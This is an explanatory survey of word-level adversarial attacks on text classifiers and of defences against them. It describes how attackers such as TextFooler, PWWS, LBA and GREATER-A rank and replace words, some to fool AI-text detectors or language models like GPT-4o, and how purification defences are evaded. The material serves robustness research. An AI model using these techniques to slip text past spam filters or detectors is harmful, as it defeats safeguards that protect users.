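# Why defences against word-substitution attacks on text classifiers fail

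## What is a word-level attack, and what can a defence do about it?

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and researchers mostly study them on public collections of film reviews (positive or negative) and news items (world, sport, business, science). A word-level attack, also called adversarial word substitution, replaces a few whole words of a text, usually with near-synonyms, so that the classifier assigns a wrong label while a human reader still understands the text the same way. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier, and a successfully altered text is called an adversarial text.

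*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical example. A neural network classified a film review as positive with 97% confidence. The reviewer found the film funny and ended by highly recommending it. When the attack replaced only the word "funny" with "laughable", the network classified the review as negative with 75% confidence. The two words differ slightly in meaning, but no one who read the closing recommendation would call the review negative.

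Many defences try to find the altered words and replace them before the text is classified. The classifier often still mislabels the resulting text. The defence may have picked the wrong word to replace, or it may have found the right word and chosen a poor replacement, and these two faults need different fixes.

Spam filters in everyday use face a related attack. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports that the security company's researchers have detected more than a million phishing emails since April that contain hidden, harmless-looking text meant to mislead both older and AI-based filters. The senders add text that the recipient never sees, rather than replacing words as in a word-substitution attack.

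### The formal set-up

Write f for the victim classifier and x for a text of n words, w₁ to wₙ, so that f(x) is the label that the classifier assigns. Each word wᵢ has a set S(wᵢ) of permitted substitutes. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, fill this set with the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space, where each word is a list of numbers and words of similar use lie close together. The attacker may leave any word alone or exchange it for a member of its set, which gives the set of all permitted rewritings:

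S_adv(x) = { w′₁ … w′ₙ : each w′ᵢ is wᵢ itself or a member of S(wᵢ) }

An adversarial text is a member x′ of this set with f(x′) ≠ f(x). If every word has 50 substitutes, the set for a 20-word review contains 51²⁰ texts, roughly 10³⁴, so neither the attacker nor the defender can try them all.

Some definitions compare f(x′) with the true label y instead of with f(x). The two kinds of definition agree when the classifier labels x correctly, and attackers normally start only from such texts.

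The formula does not require x′ to mean what x meant. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) adds three conditions: people should still give the text the same label, its meaning should stay close to the original, and it should read as natural, grammatical language. People can't judge every candidate, so a program checks them instead. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turns both texts into vectors with a sentence encoder and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.84. It also limits the attacker to 50 substitutes per word and to changing 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a long film review. Such thresholds may not preserve meaning, but they define which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

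### A toy classifier

This invented classifier is small enough to work through by hand. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights, and outputs "positive" if the sum is above zero and "negative" otherwise. Its input is "a slow film but superb acting".

| Word | Weight | Score after deleting the word |
|---|---|---|
| slow | −1.0 | 2.8 |
| superb | +2.5 | −0.7 |
| acting | +0.3 | 1.5 |
| a, film, but | 0 | 1.8 |

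The full text scores −1.0 + 2.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, so the label is "positive". Suppose "tremendous" is a permitted substitute for "superb" but has a weight of only +0.4, perhaps because few training reviews contained it. Then "a slow film but tremendous acting" scores −1.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.3 and the label flips to "negative", though a reader would notice hardly any difference.

In a real neural network classifier, the effect of a word depends on the words around it. The additive toy model leaves this out, so it can show how an error arises, but we can't use it to estimate how often errors occur.

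### How word substitution differs from misspelling and rewriting

An attacker could also flip the label by misspelling "superb" as "supreb". The toy classifier has no weight for that string, so the score drops to −0.7. But a spelling checker in front of the classifier would restore "superb", which is why Ren and colleagues rule out misspellings. The checker would leave "tremendous" alone because it is a correctly spelled word in a grammatical sentence. Bouri and colleagues accordingly describe spelling and grammar correction as a reasonable defence against character-level attacks but generally useless against word-level ones.

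Sentence-level attacks, at the other end, paraphrase a whole sentence or insert a new one. They give the attacker more freedom, but Bouri and colleagues object that the paraphrases often change the meaning. A word-level attack keeps the length and order of the text, so x and x′ line up word for word and the altered positions can be counted. A defence that tries to find and correct the altered words depends on this alignment, which a paraphrase doesn't provide.

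### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the classifier. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. The toy classifier's gradients are its weights, so the attacker can pick out "superb" immediately. Jin and colleagues call the choice of words trivial in this case.

In the black-box case, the attacker can only send in texts and see what the classifier returns. If it returns confidence scores, the attacker can delete "superb", see the toy's score fall from 1.8 to −0.7, and conclude that the word matters. If it returns only labels, most single changes have no visible effect. For example, the toy text is still labelled "positive" after deleting either "slow" or "acting". In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that the label-only case is the realistic one,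 because most commercial interfaces do not return confidence scores. Queries also cost money, and sending many near-identical texts may give the attacker away. By Guo and colleagues' count, TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' score-based attack, needs an average of 110 queries for a short film review and 733 for a long one.

An attacker doesn't have to query the victim model during the search. *SEP-Attack* (2026) builds a few candidate texts against substitute models, then tries them on the victim and counts the attack as a success if any of them works.

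Letting attackers see only a classifier's labels hinders them but gives little protection. Guo and colleagues ran attacks that used only labels and made at most 50 queries per short film review. The attacks flipped the label for 91% of reviews with BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. They did so for 90% with the chat model LLaMA 2, 97% with the chat model Vicuna, and 72% with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. These models are all old now, so the figures do not carry over directly to current ones, but the weakness is not limited to small classifiers.

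### Altered words, important words and attackable positions

Three notions of position are easy to run together, and much of the trouble with defences comes from doing so.

An altered word is one that the attacker has replaced. Anyone who has both x and x′ can identify the altered words by comparing the two texts, but the defender has only x′.

A word is important if the classifier's current prediction depends strongly on it. The usual test is to delete or hide the word and measure how far the score for the predicted label falls. In the original toy text, "superb" is the most important word, with a fall of 2.5.

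A position is attackable if some permitted substitute would move the prediction strongly towards a wrong label. How far the prediction can move depends on the gap between the present word and the attacker's best substitute on its list. For "superb" the gap is 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1, more than the 1.8 that the attacker has to overcome.

In this example the important word is also the attackable one, but the two can differ. If the only permitted substitute for "superb" had a weight of +2.4, "superb" would be just as important, but an attacker would gain almost nothing by replacing it. "Film" has a weight of zero, so deleting it doesn't change the score, and by the usual test it is the least important word in the sentence. But if it had a permitted substitute with a weight of −2.0, replacing it would bring the score to −0.2 and flip the label.

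For each word, Ren and colleagues measure both how much the true label's probability falls when the word becomes unknown to the classifier and how much it falls when the word is replaced with its most damaging synonym. Other work uses the term "vulnerable" more loosely. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) scores how "vulnerable" a word is by the drop in the correct label's output when a mask hides the word, without considering substitutes. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021), in its description of attacks, also calls words vulnerable if they strongly influence the output.

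Ranking words by hiding each one in turn is a sensible shortcut for an attacker. It takes n queries for a text of n words, far fewer than trying every substitute in every position, and if an important word has no useful substitute, the attacker moves on to the next. The shortcut works less well for a defender, because the most important word in the attacked text may not be the one the attacker changed. The attacked toy text, "a slow film but tremendous acting", scores −0.3. Deleting "slow" raises the score to 0.7 and turns the label back to "positive", while deleting "tremendous" lowers it to −0.7. The most important word is now "slow", which the attacker never touched, and the altered word, "tremendous", looks like one of the few that count against the current label. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for words that look out of place in their context, whatever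 their weight in the prediction.

### Four families of defence

Robust training changes the classifier by training it on attacked texts or on word vectors shifted in a harmful direction. A certified guarantee is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S_adv(x), so no search within that set can succeed. Detection decides whether a text has been attacked, but does not necessarily repair it. A reconstruction defence edits or rewrites the input before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. Some authors call this purification.

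*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) has a category called "perturbation identification and correction", which covers much of what reconstruction defences do. The name implies that a defence first finds the altered words and then fixes them.

Each family of defences requires something that a defender may not have. Robust training requires access to the model and a lot of computation, and it gives no guarantee against attacks not covered in training. Many certified methods assume that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms, which both Bouri and colleagues and Li and colleagues call unrealistic. In the toy example, a proof would require swapping every word for the lowest-weighted word on its list and checking that the sum stays above zero. If the defender's list for "superb" lacked "tremendous", the defender could certify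 a text whose label the attacker then flips. Detection and reconstruction can work in front of a classifier that the defender cannot retrain. Zhu and colleagues state that their detector must therefore work without access to the model's internals, without attacked texts to learn from, and with very few queries. These constraints are common for anyone who rents a classifier through a commercial interface, and they explain much of the appeal of repairing the text instead of the model.

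### Measuring an attack and a defence

Nearly every experiment reports three percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of texts labelled correctly before the attack that the classifier mislabels afterwards.

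Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly, and an attacker then flips 60 of those 90. Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 30%, and the attack success rate is 60/90, or about 67%. The three figures hang together:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A low attack success rate therefore does not by itself show that a defence works. Suppose a defence damages the classifier so badly that it labels only 50 of the 100 texts correctly, and the attacker flips 20 of those. The success rate has dropped from 67% to 40%, but accuracy under attack is still 30% and clean accuracy has fallen to 50%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which deals with attacks on classifiers in general, also notes that accuracy under attack depends on both clean accuracy and resistance to the attacker.

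Papers also differ in which texts they count when calculating the success rate. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), which is about telling machine-written text from human writing, counts only machine-written texts, because the attacker alters nothing else in that setting. Li and colleagues count all texts "attempted", but don't state that this excludes texts the classifier had already mislabelled. Only this reading fits their figures. For BERT on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, they report a clean accuracy of 94.5%, an accuracy under TextFooler of 19.1% and a success rate of 79.6%. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy gives 79.8%. The small gap probably arises because they measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and the other two figures on a random sample of 1,000 texts.

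## How does an attacker choose which words to change?

Most word-level attacks rank the positions in a text by how much each one seems to matter, then go down the ranking and try substitutes at each position until the label flips. In TextFooler, the usual reference point, Jin and colleagues score every word once, sort the words by score, and drop function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing those tends to break the grammar.

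For the word at the top of the list, TextFooler collects up to 50 near neighbours from word vectors built for finding synonyms. It keeps the neighbours that have the same part of speech, puts each one into the text, and discards any that change the sentence's meaning too much according to an automatic measure. It then runs the victim classifier on the remaining candidates. If any flip the label, the attack picks the one of these closest in meaning to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the true label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

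TextFooler ranks the words only once, on the unaltered text, which keeps the number of queries low. For a text of 20 words with 50 substitutes each, it needs at most 20 queries to rank the words and 1,000 to test the substitutes. A plain greedy search, which tries every substitute in every remaining position before each change, could need 10,500.

### Four ways to score a position

Write p(x) for the score that the victim classifier gives to the true label of text x. TextFooler scores a word by deleting it:

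D(wᵢ) = p(x) − p(x without wᵢ)

If the deletion also flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word further up the list.

*BERT-ATTACK* masks the word instead of deleting it:

M(wᵢ) = p(x) − p(x with wᵢ masked)

The attack then changes only words in a fixed percentage at the top of the ranking. It differs from TextFooler mainly in where the substitutes come from. BERT, used as a language model, generates candidates that fit each position, covering the whole text in one pass. The attack leaves the original words visible during this pass because, with "cat" masked in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well generate "dog". BERT also doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, so for reviews the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

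An attacker with access to the model can use the size of the gradient instead:

G(wᵢ) = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

Here eᵢ is the vector that represents the word, and L is the classifier's loss, which grows as the true label's probability falls. One backward pass through the network scores every word. An attacker without access to the classifier's gradients can use another model's instead. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with an attack called GREATER-A. They train a small network to predict gradient sizes from the internal states of an openly available model, and use the classifier's outputs to correct for differences between the two models.

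None of these three scores takes any account of the available substitutes. Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), the attack by Ren and colleagues, does. It combines the two falls in probability described earlier, one when the word becomes unknown (its saliency, S) and one when its most damaging synonym replaces it (Δ):

S(wᵢ) = p(x) − p(x with wᵢ unknown)

Δ(wᵢ) = max over synonyms w′ of [ p(x) − p(x with w′ in place of wᵢ) ]

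The ranking multiplies the two, after turning the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one:

H(wᵢ) = ( e^S(wᵢ) / Σₖ e^S(wₖ) ) × Δ(wᵢ)

The second factor usually affects the ranking more. Saliencies are differences between probabilities, so they lie between −1 and 1, and no word's weight can be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times another's. In a long text, where most saliencies are close to zero, the weights are nearly equal and PWWS ranks words almost entirely by the effect of their best substitute. PWWS therefore comes close to ranking positions by how attackable they are, whereas deletion, masking and gradient size estimate how important a word is.

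### Both rankings in the toy example

The toy review "a slow film but superb acting" scores 1.8. Suppose the attacker can replace "superb" only with "tremendous" (+0.4) and "slow" only with "sluggish" (−2.0), and can't change the other words.

| Word | Fall in score when deleted | Best substitute | Fall in score when substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.5 | tremendous | 2.1 |
| acting | 0.3 | none | 0 |
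| a, film, but | 0 | none | 0 |
| slow | −1.0 | sluggish | 1.0 |

"Slow" ranks last when words are scored by deletion, because removing it makes the review look more positive, but it ranks second when they are scored by substitution. An attacker who wants a negative label can weaken the praise or sharpen the criticism, and deletion scores only show where weakening the praise would work.

The wrong order does no harm here because replacing "superb" flips the label by itself, but it matters when the best word to replace has only weak substitutes. If "tremendous" had a weight of +1.5, substituting it for "superb" would lower the score only to 0.8, and the attacker would also have to replace "slow" with "sluggish" to reach −0.2. TextFooler would eventually get to "slow" at the bottom of its list, but an attack that stopped after the top half of the ranking would not.

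PWWS ranks "slow" second. With the toy's scores in place of probabilities, H is about 1.51 for "superb", 0.02 for "slow" and 0 for "acting". Gradient size also ranks "slow" second, but only because the toy's gradients are its weights, and taking their size removes the minus sign from the weight of "slow". It also gives "acting" a positive score, even though that word has no substitutes.

### How much the choice of position matters

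Jin and colleagues tested their ranking by comparing it with random selection. They made TextFooler select words at random, but kept the share of words changed and the method for finding substitutes the same. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the ranking and 68.3% without it. On news items, it was 12.5% with the ranking and 80.8% without it. For the film reviews, this means the attack succeeded 87% of the time with the ranking and 21% without it.

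The GREATER-A experiments found a smaller difference. In this attack, the attacker alters a machine-written text until a detector labels it human. Against a detector built on the language model XLM-RoBERTa, the full attack succeeded on 96.58% of texts. When Li and colleagues chose the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, the rate fell by 20.81 points to 75.77%. The texts averaged over 600 tokens, and the attack could change up to 30% of them, so even a random attacker had many chances to change tokens that affected the detector's decision. Using worse substitutes weakened the attack nearly as much as choosing worse positions. A version of GREATER-A that ranked whole words succeeded on 96.38% of texts with its usual substitutes and on 80.89% with dictionary synonyms.

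Older results on PWWS also suggest that ranking words by importance helps an attacker little by itself. Ren and colleagues compared replacing words in order of saliency with replacing them in reading order, using the best synonym at each position both times. Across six pairs of classifier and dataset, the saliency ranking did better in three, worse in two and the same in one. The combined PWWS score did better than both in all six. Choosing good synonyms made a much larger difference than choosing the order. For a convolutional network on long film reviews, accuracy under attack was 45% with random synonyms, 10% with the best synonyms in reading order, and 5.5% with PWWS.

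Many early papers introduced a new search method and a new list of permitted substitutes together, so readers could not tell which of the two had raised the success rate. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods while holding the permitted changes fixed. The attacks targeted BERT and an older recurrent network, so the absolute numbers are out of date, but the comparison between methods is still useful. The results below are for BERT on short film reviews, with substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings.

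| How the attack orders its changes | Attack success rate | Queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 48.8% | 49 |
| Deletion | 53.6% | 59 |
| Gradient size | 56.6% | 46 |
| PWWS | 73.6% | 205 |
| Greedy: best substitution at any position | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, keeping the 8 best texts | 81.2% | 632 |

Ranking words by the effect of deleting them gained only 5 points over random order. Trying the substitutes before ordering the words, as PWWS does, gained another 20 points but took more than three times as many queries.

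The size of these gaps depends on the setting. With a much stricter list of synonyms, attacks using any of the four rankings or random order succeeded on 17% to 21% of the same film reviews, and random order did slightly better than ranking by deletion. Few words had a usable substitute, so there was little to rank. On long Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, attacks succeeded 91.9% of the time with ranking by deletion, compared with 72.3% with random order.

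Jin and colleagues probably found a large effect because they held the share of changed words equal. Their random attacker had to stop after changing about a sixth of a film review. Yoo and colleagues let the random attacker continue until it had tried every word, and it often succeeded, though it damaged the text more. On the Yelp reviews whose classification every method flipped, random order changed 7.5% of the words, deletion 5.1%, PWWS 3.1% and greedy search 2.5%. So a good ranking mainly reduces the number of changes an attacker has to make, and it raises the success rate a lot when a rule limits those changes.

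### Words that flip the label only together

A ranking scores each word separately, which fails when one word can make up for the loss of another. A second invented classifier scores a review by taking the weight of its most positive word and subtracting 1. In "superb acting and a wonderful script", "superb" and "wonderful" both weigh +2.5, so the score is 1.5. Deleting either word leaves the score unchanged because the other is still there, so both get an importance of zero.

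Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" each have a permitted substitute with a weight of +0.4. Replacing one word leaves the score at 1.5, while replacing both brings it to −0.6 and flips the label. TextFooler would miss this because it keeps a substitute only if it lowers the true label's score. Replacing "superb" alone does not lower the score, so TextFooler would leave it unchanged and then do the same with "wonderful". Trying substitutes at every position before each change would not find the pair either, since no single change lowers the score.

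Guo and colleagues point to another weakness of greedy search. It never revises a change after moving on to the next position, so each decision rules out some combinations of changes.

Beam search partly avoids this by carrying several altered texts forward at once. Genetic algorithms also combine changes from different texts. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, store each candidate text as a list of positions and replacements, and keep a population of 60. Their attack, GAversary, picks positions at random instead of ranking them. It makes each new candidate from two existing ones, copying each of their replacements with a probability of one half. If one parent has replaced "superb" and the other "wonderful", a quarter of their offspring will have both replacements, which together flip the label.

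In its best case, GAversary cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an attack that takes its substitutes from BERT, cut it to 27.6%. But GAversary changed almost twice as many words, and Singh and colleagues did not require substitutes to keep the same part of speech or a similar meaning. Part of GAversary's advantage may therefore come from looser rules rather than from its search.

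Attackers seem to need such combinations only rarely. In the 2020 comparison, keeping eight texts instead of one raised the success rate by less than 3 points on the film reviews in the table, and by about as much on the Yelp reviews. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular for models like BERT, meaning that each further change tends to add less than it would have added earlier. In such problems, greedy choices come close to the best possible result. The "superb" and "wonderful" example breaks this pattern because the second change produces the whole effect, but for these classifiers such cases seem to account for a small share of the texts that greedy search fails to flip. An attacker loses far more by ranking words by deletion, which ignores the substitutes.

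### What is left when the attacker sees only labels

All four scores need the classifier's confidence or its gradients, so an attacker who sees only labels can't compute any of them. In a label-only attack, the attacker instead replaces words at random until the label flips, then tries to bring the text as close to the original as possible without flipping the label back.

The toy classifier shows why this helps. Suppose random replacement has produced "a sluggish film but tremendous acting", which scores −1.3. If the attacker puts back "slow", the score rises to −0.3 and the label stays negative, so that change was not needed. If the attacker puts back "superb" instead, the score rises to 0.8 and the label returns to positive, so that change was necessary. Near the boundary between two labels, an attacker can therefore work out which positions matter from the label alone.

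LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, builds a ranking out of such answers. After the random start it repeatedly picks one of the changed positions and proposes a random synonym for it. It counts how often each position has been among the changed ones when the label was wrong, and turns the counts into position scores A. It multiplies A by a quality score Q, which rewards similar meaning, few changes and fluent wording. The product π = A × Q then enters an acceptance rule that LBA takes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution:

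α = min( 1, [ π(x′) g(x*|x′) ] / [ π(x*) g(x′|x*) ] )

x* is the current text, x′ is the proposal, and g gives the probability of moving from one to the other, based on how similar each is to the original. LBA accepts the proposal if α exceeds a random number, and only then uses a query on it. Because LBA sometimes accepts a worse text and can change the same position again, it can revise early decisions, unlike a greedy search.

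Most of the success in flipping the label comes from the random start. In Guo and colleagues' tests, LBA and four rival label-only attacks shared one starting procedure, and all five reached the 91% success rate against BERT reported earlier. TextFooler had access to confidence scores but reached only 14% with the same 50 queries, because ranking the words in a 20-word review takes 20 queries before the first substitution. LBA changed 14% of the words, while the other label-only attacks changed between 22% and 31%. Learning from past flips helped moderately. When LBA used the position scores as well as the quality score, the share of accepted proposals that flipped the label rose from 22% to 29%.

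Random starts can also damage the meaning of a short text. Ten volunteers labelled 50 of the short film reviews that LBA had altered, and their labels matched the true ones 70.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for long reviews. LBA therefore probably succeeded on some short reviews by changing their actual sentiment.

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) summarises how other label-only attacks estimate word importance. TextHacker keeps a table of which edits have flipped the label, much as LBA does. LimeAttack ranks words with a method designed to explain individual predictions. VIWHard uses a local substitute classifier to train a model that recognises important words, so it can choose which positions to change without querying the victim.

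### Does attackability belong to the text or to the attack?

Some evidence suggests that certain texts are inherently easy to attack. If so, a defender could find them in advance and protect them. Chen and colleagues describe fragile texts whose classification flips after a few word changes, even at random positions. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real news article as fake and much harder to do the reverse, so a text's true label can also affect how easy it is to attack.

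Which changes work also depends on the classifier. Jin and colleagues altered long film reviews to fool BERT, then gave them to two older networks. The networks labelled 84% and 85% of them correctly, about 5 points below their accuracy on unaltered reviews. Changes made to fool BERT worked much better against other models when the task was to judge whether one short sentence follows from another. They cut the accuracy of two other models from about 85% to between 55% and 58%.

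Which texts are easiest to attack depends on the attack method, even when the classifier stays the same. Raina and Gales (2023) compared four attack methods in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* and found little agreement on which texts were the most attackable. They could train a detector to identify attackable texts for a classifier it had not seen, but it did not carry over well from one attack method to another.

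OASIS exploits this disagreement by running three label-only attacks one after another on the same text, with a shared limit of 1,000 queries. If one attack fails, the next starts from the original text. Against a convolutional network on short film-review sentences, the three attacks succeeded separately on 36.5%, 32.9% and 22.4% of texts, and together on 52.3%. If the weaker attacks had only flipped texts that the strongest one could already flip, the total would have stayed near 36.5%. Some of the gain may come from the fresh starts, since a second run of the same attack might flip a few more texts. The gain was much smaller against a version of the language model Qwen2.5 trained to sort questions by topic, where the chain reached 56.5% and its strongest member reached 55.8% alone.

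A text that survives one attack may still fall to another that searches differently. Two attackers can also flip the same label by changing different words, which makes it harder for a defender to guess what was altered from its own word ranking.

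## How do defences rebuild a suspicious text?

A defence that rebuilds texts has to choose which words to change and what to replace them with. Some defences make these choices in two steps, with a separate program for each. Others change words at random several times and combine the results. Still others use a large language model to make both choices by rewriting the whole text.

### Find the altered words, then replace them

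DISP ("Learning to Discriminate Perturbations"), published by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues in 2019, uses two networks to rebuild a text. This description follows *TextShelter* (2025), a paper on a later defence. The first network, the discriminator, estimates how likely it is that an attacker changed each word. For each word it flags, the second network, the estimator, uses the surrounding words to predict the embedding of the word that should be there. The victim classifier needs a word rather than an embedding, so DISP looks up the word whose embedding is closest to the prediction.

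Localisation comes before repair, so its mistakes carry over. The estimator leaves in place any altered word that the discriminator missed, and replaces any innocent word that the discriminator flagged. *TextShelter* found in its experiments that DISP "repaired" words that contained no error. The estimator may also have too little context to predict a word in a short text, and if the attacker altered several words, part of the context is altered too. For example, "but" in "a slow film but ___ acting" suggests that praise follows, whereas "wooden" and "superb" would fit equally well in "a slow film with ___ acting".

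Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, added a check on the whole text before any repair. The victim classifier first labels the text as usual. A detector then computes how strongly each word affects that label, using four gradient-based measures, and decides from the pattern whether someone has attacked the text. If the detector finds nothing wrong, the first label stands. Otherwise a corrector looks for suspect words, using one of the four measures. Writing R for a word's importance, it suspects every word with

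R(wᵢ) > β (R_max − R_min) + R_min

The corrector replaces each suspicious word with its most common dictionary synonym, and the classifier labels the new text. The corrector doesn't try to recover the original word. Attackers tend to swap in rare words, which classifiers handle badly, so a common synonym may be enough for the classifier to label the text correctly.

The setting β = 0.4 worked best. In the attacked toy text, "a slow film but tremendous acting", each word's importance is the size of its weight: 1.0 for "slow", 0.4 for "tremendous", 0.3 for "acting" and 0 for the rest. Only "slow" exceeds the threshold of 0.4, so the corrector would replace the wrong word.

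On real texts TextShield did much better than this. It raised BERT's accuracy on news items altered by TextFooler from 45.5% to 89.5%, and on film reviews from 28.0% to 86.5%. Texts altered by BERT-ATTACK were harder to repair, and accuracy on news rose from 9.6% to 63.0%. Shen and colleagues generated the attacked texts against the classifier alone, so the attacker never had to get past the corrector. This test was so mild that the defended classifier scored higher on film reviews altered by a genetic algorithm (90.5%) than on clean ones (88.3%).

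Shen and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing which words to replace. Picking nouns and verbs instead of salient words lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points, and picking rare words lowered it by 7 to 11. Choosing salient words therefore helped, but by much less than the defence as a whole usually did. Swapping in common synonyms seems to help a lot even when the choice of words is crude.

### Hide words at random and combine the results

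Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, did without the search for altered words. They took the idea from image classification, where some defences add random noise to a picture and use a generative model to remove the noise, ideally along with the attacker's changes. In their version for text, the noise consists of blanks, and the model that removes it is a masked language model, which has learned to fill blanks from context. BERT is one. The procedure has four steps:

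1. Make N copies of the incoming text. Li and colleagues used N = 10.
2. In each copy, hide randomly chosen words behind masks, and insert extra masks at random places.
3. Let the masked language model fill every mask.
4. Run the classifier F on each filled copy X̂ᵢ, average the label probabilities, and choose the label with the highest average:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ softmax( F(X̂ᵢ) )

Li and colleagues don't give the share of words that they hide. Later methods of this kind hide or corrupt between 25% and 30%.

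This design does not try to locate the altered words, and is as likely to hide one of them as any other word. The toy classifier shows how it can still work. Suppose a defence makes 11 copies of "a slow film but tremendous acting", hides two of the six words in each, has the language model fill the gaps, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's labels. Suppose the language model replaces "tremendous" with "great" (+2.0) and "slow" with "short" (0), and restores every other word.

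There are 15 ways to choose two words out of six. In 9 of them the defence hides "tremendous", "slow" or both, and the score rises above zero. In the other 6 it stays at −0.3. Each copy therefore has a 60% chance of being positive, and the majority is positive about 75% of the time. If only hiding "tremendous" helped, each copy's chance would be one in three, and the majority would be positive only about 12% of the time. The defence therefore usually succeeds here only because the language model erases a genuine criticism, "slow", from some of the copies. The same process could erase the deciding criticism from a review that really is negative.

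The main experiments used 1,000 IMDB film reviews and 1,000 AG News texts. The attacks ran against the defended classifier, with either about a dozen or about 50 substitutes allowed per word. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| BERT classifier | Clean texts | TextFooler, 12 substitutes | BERT-ATTACK, 12 substitutes | TextFooler, 50 substitutes | BERT-ATTACK, 48 substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
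| Film reviews, no defence | 94.1 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Film reviews, purification | 93.0 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 51.0 | 44.5 |
| News, no defence | 92.0 | 32.8 | 34.3 | 19.4 | 14.1 |
| News, purification | 90.6 | 61.5 | 49.7 | 34.9 | 22.5 |

Purification did much better on film reviews, which average 220 words, than on news items, which average 40. A long review gives the language model more context, and the verdict usually appears in several places. The attacker also had a lot of freedom on the news items, because Li and colleagues required a sentence similarity of only 0.5, well below the 0.84 in the 2021 benchmark described earlier. They also tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but their figures for the undefended model are identical for the two collections, which looks like a copying mistake.

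The purification rows in the table describe a single BERT model that did both the filling and the classifying. Its training included small harmful shifts to the word vectors, so the classifier itself was changed too. Li and colleagues tested these components separately in a smaller experiment on 100 film reviews, with TextFooler limited to 12 substitutes per word. Undefended BERT scored 10% under this attack.

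| Version of the defence | Accuracy under attack, one copy | Accuracy under attack, several copies |
|---|---|---|
| Filling by a separate BERT, ordinary classifier | 20% | 72% |
| One model trained for filling and classifying | 45% | 76% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 63% | 86% |

With an ordinary classifier, using one rebuilt copy was hardly better than no defence. One probable reason is that the classifier's answer changes from query to query when it depends on a single random copy. TextFooler sends hundreds of queries and stops at the first wrong label, so it can succeed when a copy happens to be mislabelled. With one copy, the first version in the table mislabelled 13% of clean reviews. Averaging over several copies makes these chance errors rarer, but adding still more copies brought no further gain. Li and colleagues suspect that smoother averages help the attacker see small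 differences between substitutes.

The rebuilt texts were often far from the originals. One review contained the phrase "an avid consumer of new technology", which TextFooler, attacking the defended classifier, changed to "an amateur consumers of newly technologies". In one of the purified copies, BERT changed "newly" back to "new" but left "amateur" and several other altered words. Despite these remaining changes, the classifier still gave the review the right label with about 80% confidence. Purification also forced the attacker to change many more words than against the undefended classifier, which left the attacked text barely English.

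### How much of the gain comes from rebuilding?

Two later methods make it possible to separate the effect of repairing the text from that of confusing the attacker. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) hides 30% of the words in each of 11 copies of the text, fills the gaps with a language model, and classifies the results with a separate model. Gietz and Kalita trained the language model further on ordinary texts from the same collection, but left the classifier unchanged and used no adversarial training.

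Gietz and Kalita compared three ways of combining the classifier's predictions for the copies. Suppose there are five copies and two labels, and the classifier gives four of the copies the first label. Averaging the probabilities might give 0.73 for the first label and 0.27 for the second. Reporting each label's share of the votes gives 0.8 and 0.2. Reporting only the winner gives 1 and 0. On news items, BERT's accuracy under attack by TextFooler depended heavily on this choice.

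| What the attacker sees | 12 substitutes | 50 substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| Average probabilities | 63.9% | 53.5% |
| Share of votes | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| Winner only | 85.8% | 84.0% |

The last two rules pick the same label from the same copies, so the 15-point gap between them in the right-hand column comes entirely from hiding the vote shares. An attacker who sees only the winning label can't detect smaller shifts in the vote until the majority flips. TextFooler needs those smaller shifts to rank words, but the label-only attacks described earlier don't. The 84.0% may therefore be due more to TextFooler's limits than to the rebuilt texts. Gietz and Kalita themselves call for attacks that can cope with majority voting.

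With average probabilities and 12 substitutes, MaskPure's 63.9% on news was close to the 61.5% that Li and colleagues reported. On film reviews it scored lower, 73.0% compared with 81.5%, though Gietz and Kalita tested only 100 reviews. MaskPure also comes with a modest, approximate guarantee that, at this masking rate, more than half of the news items keep the right label after any change to a single word.

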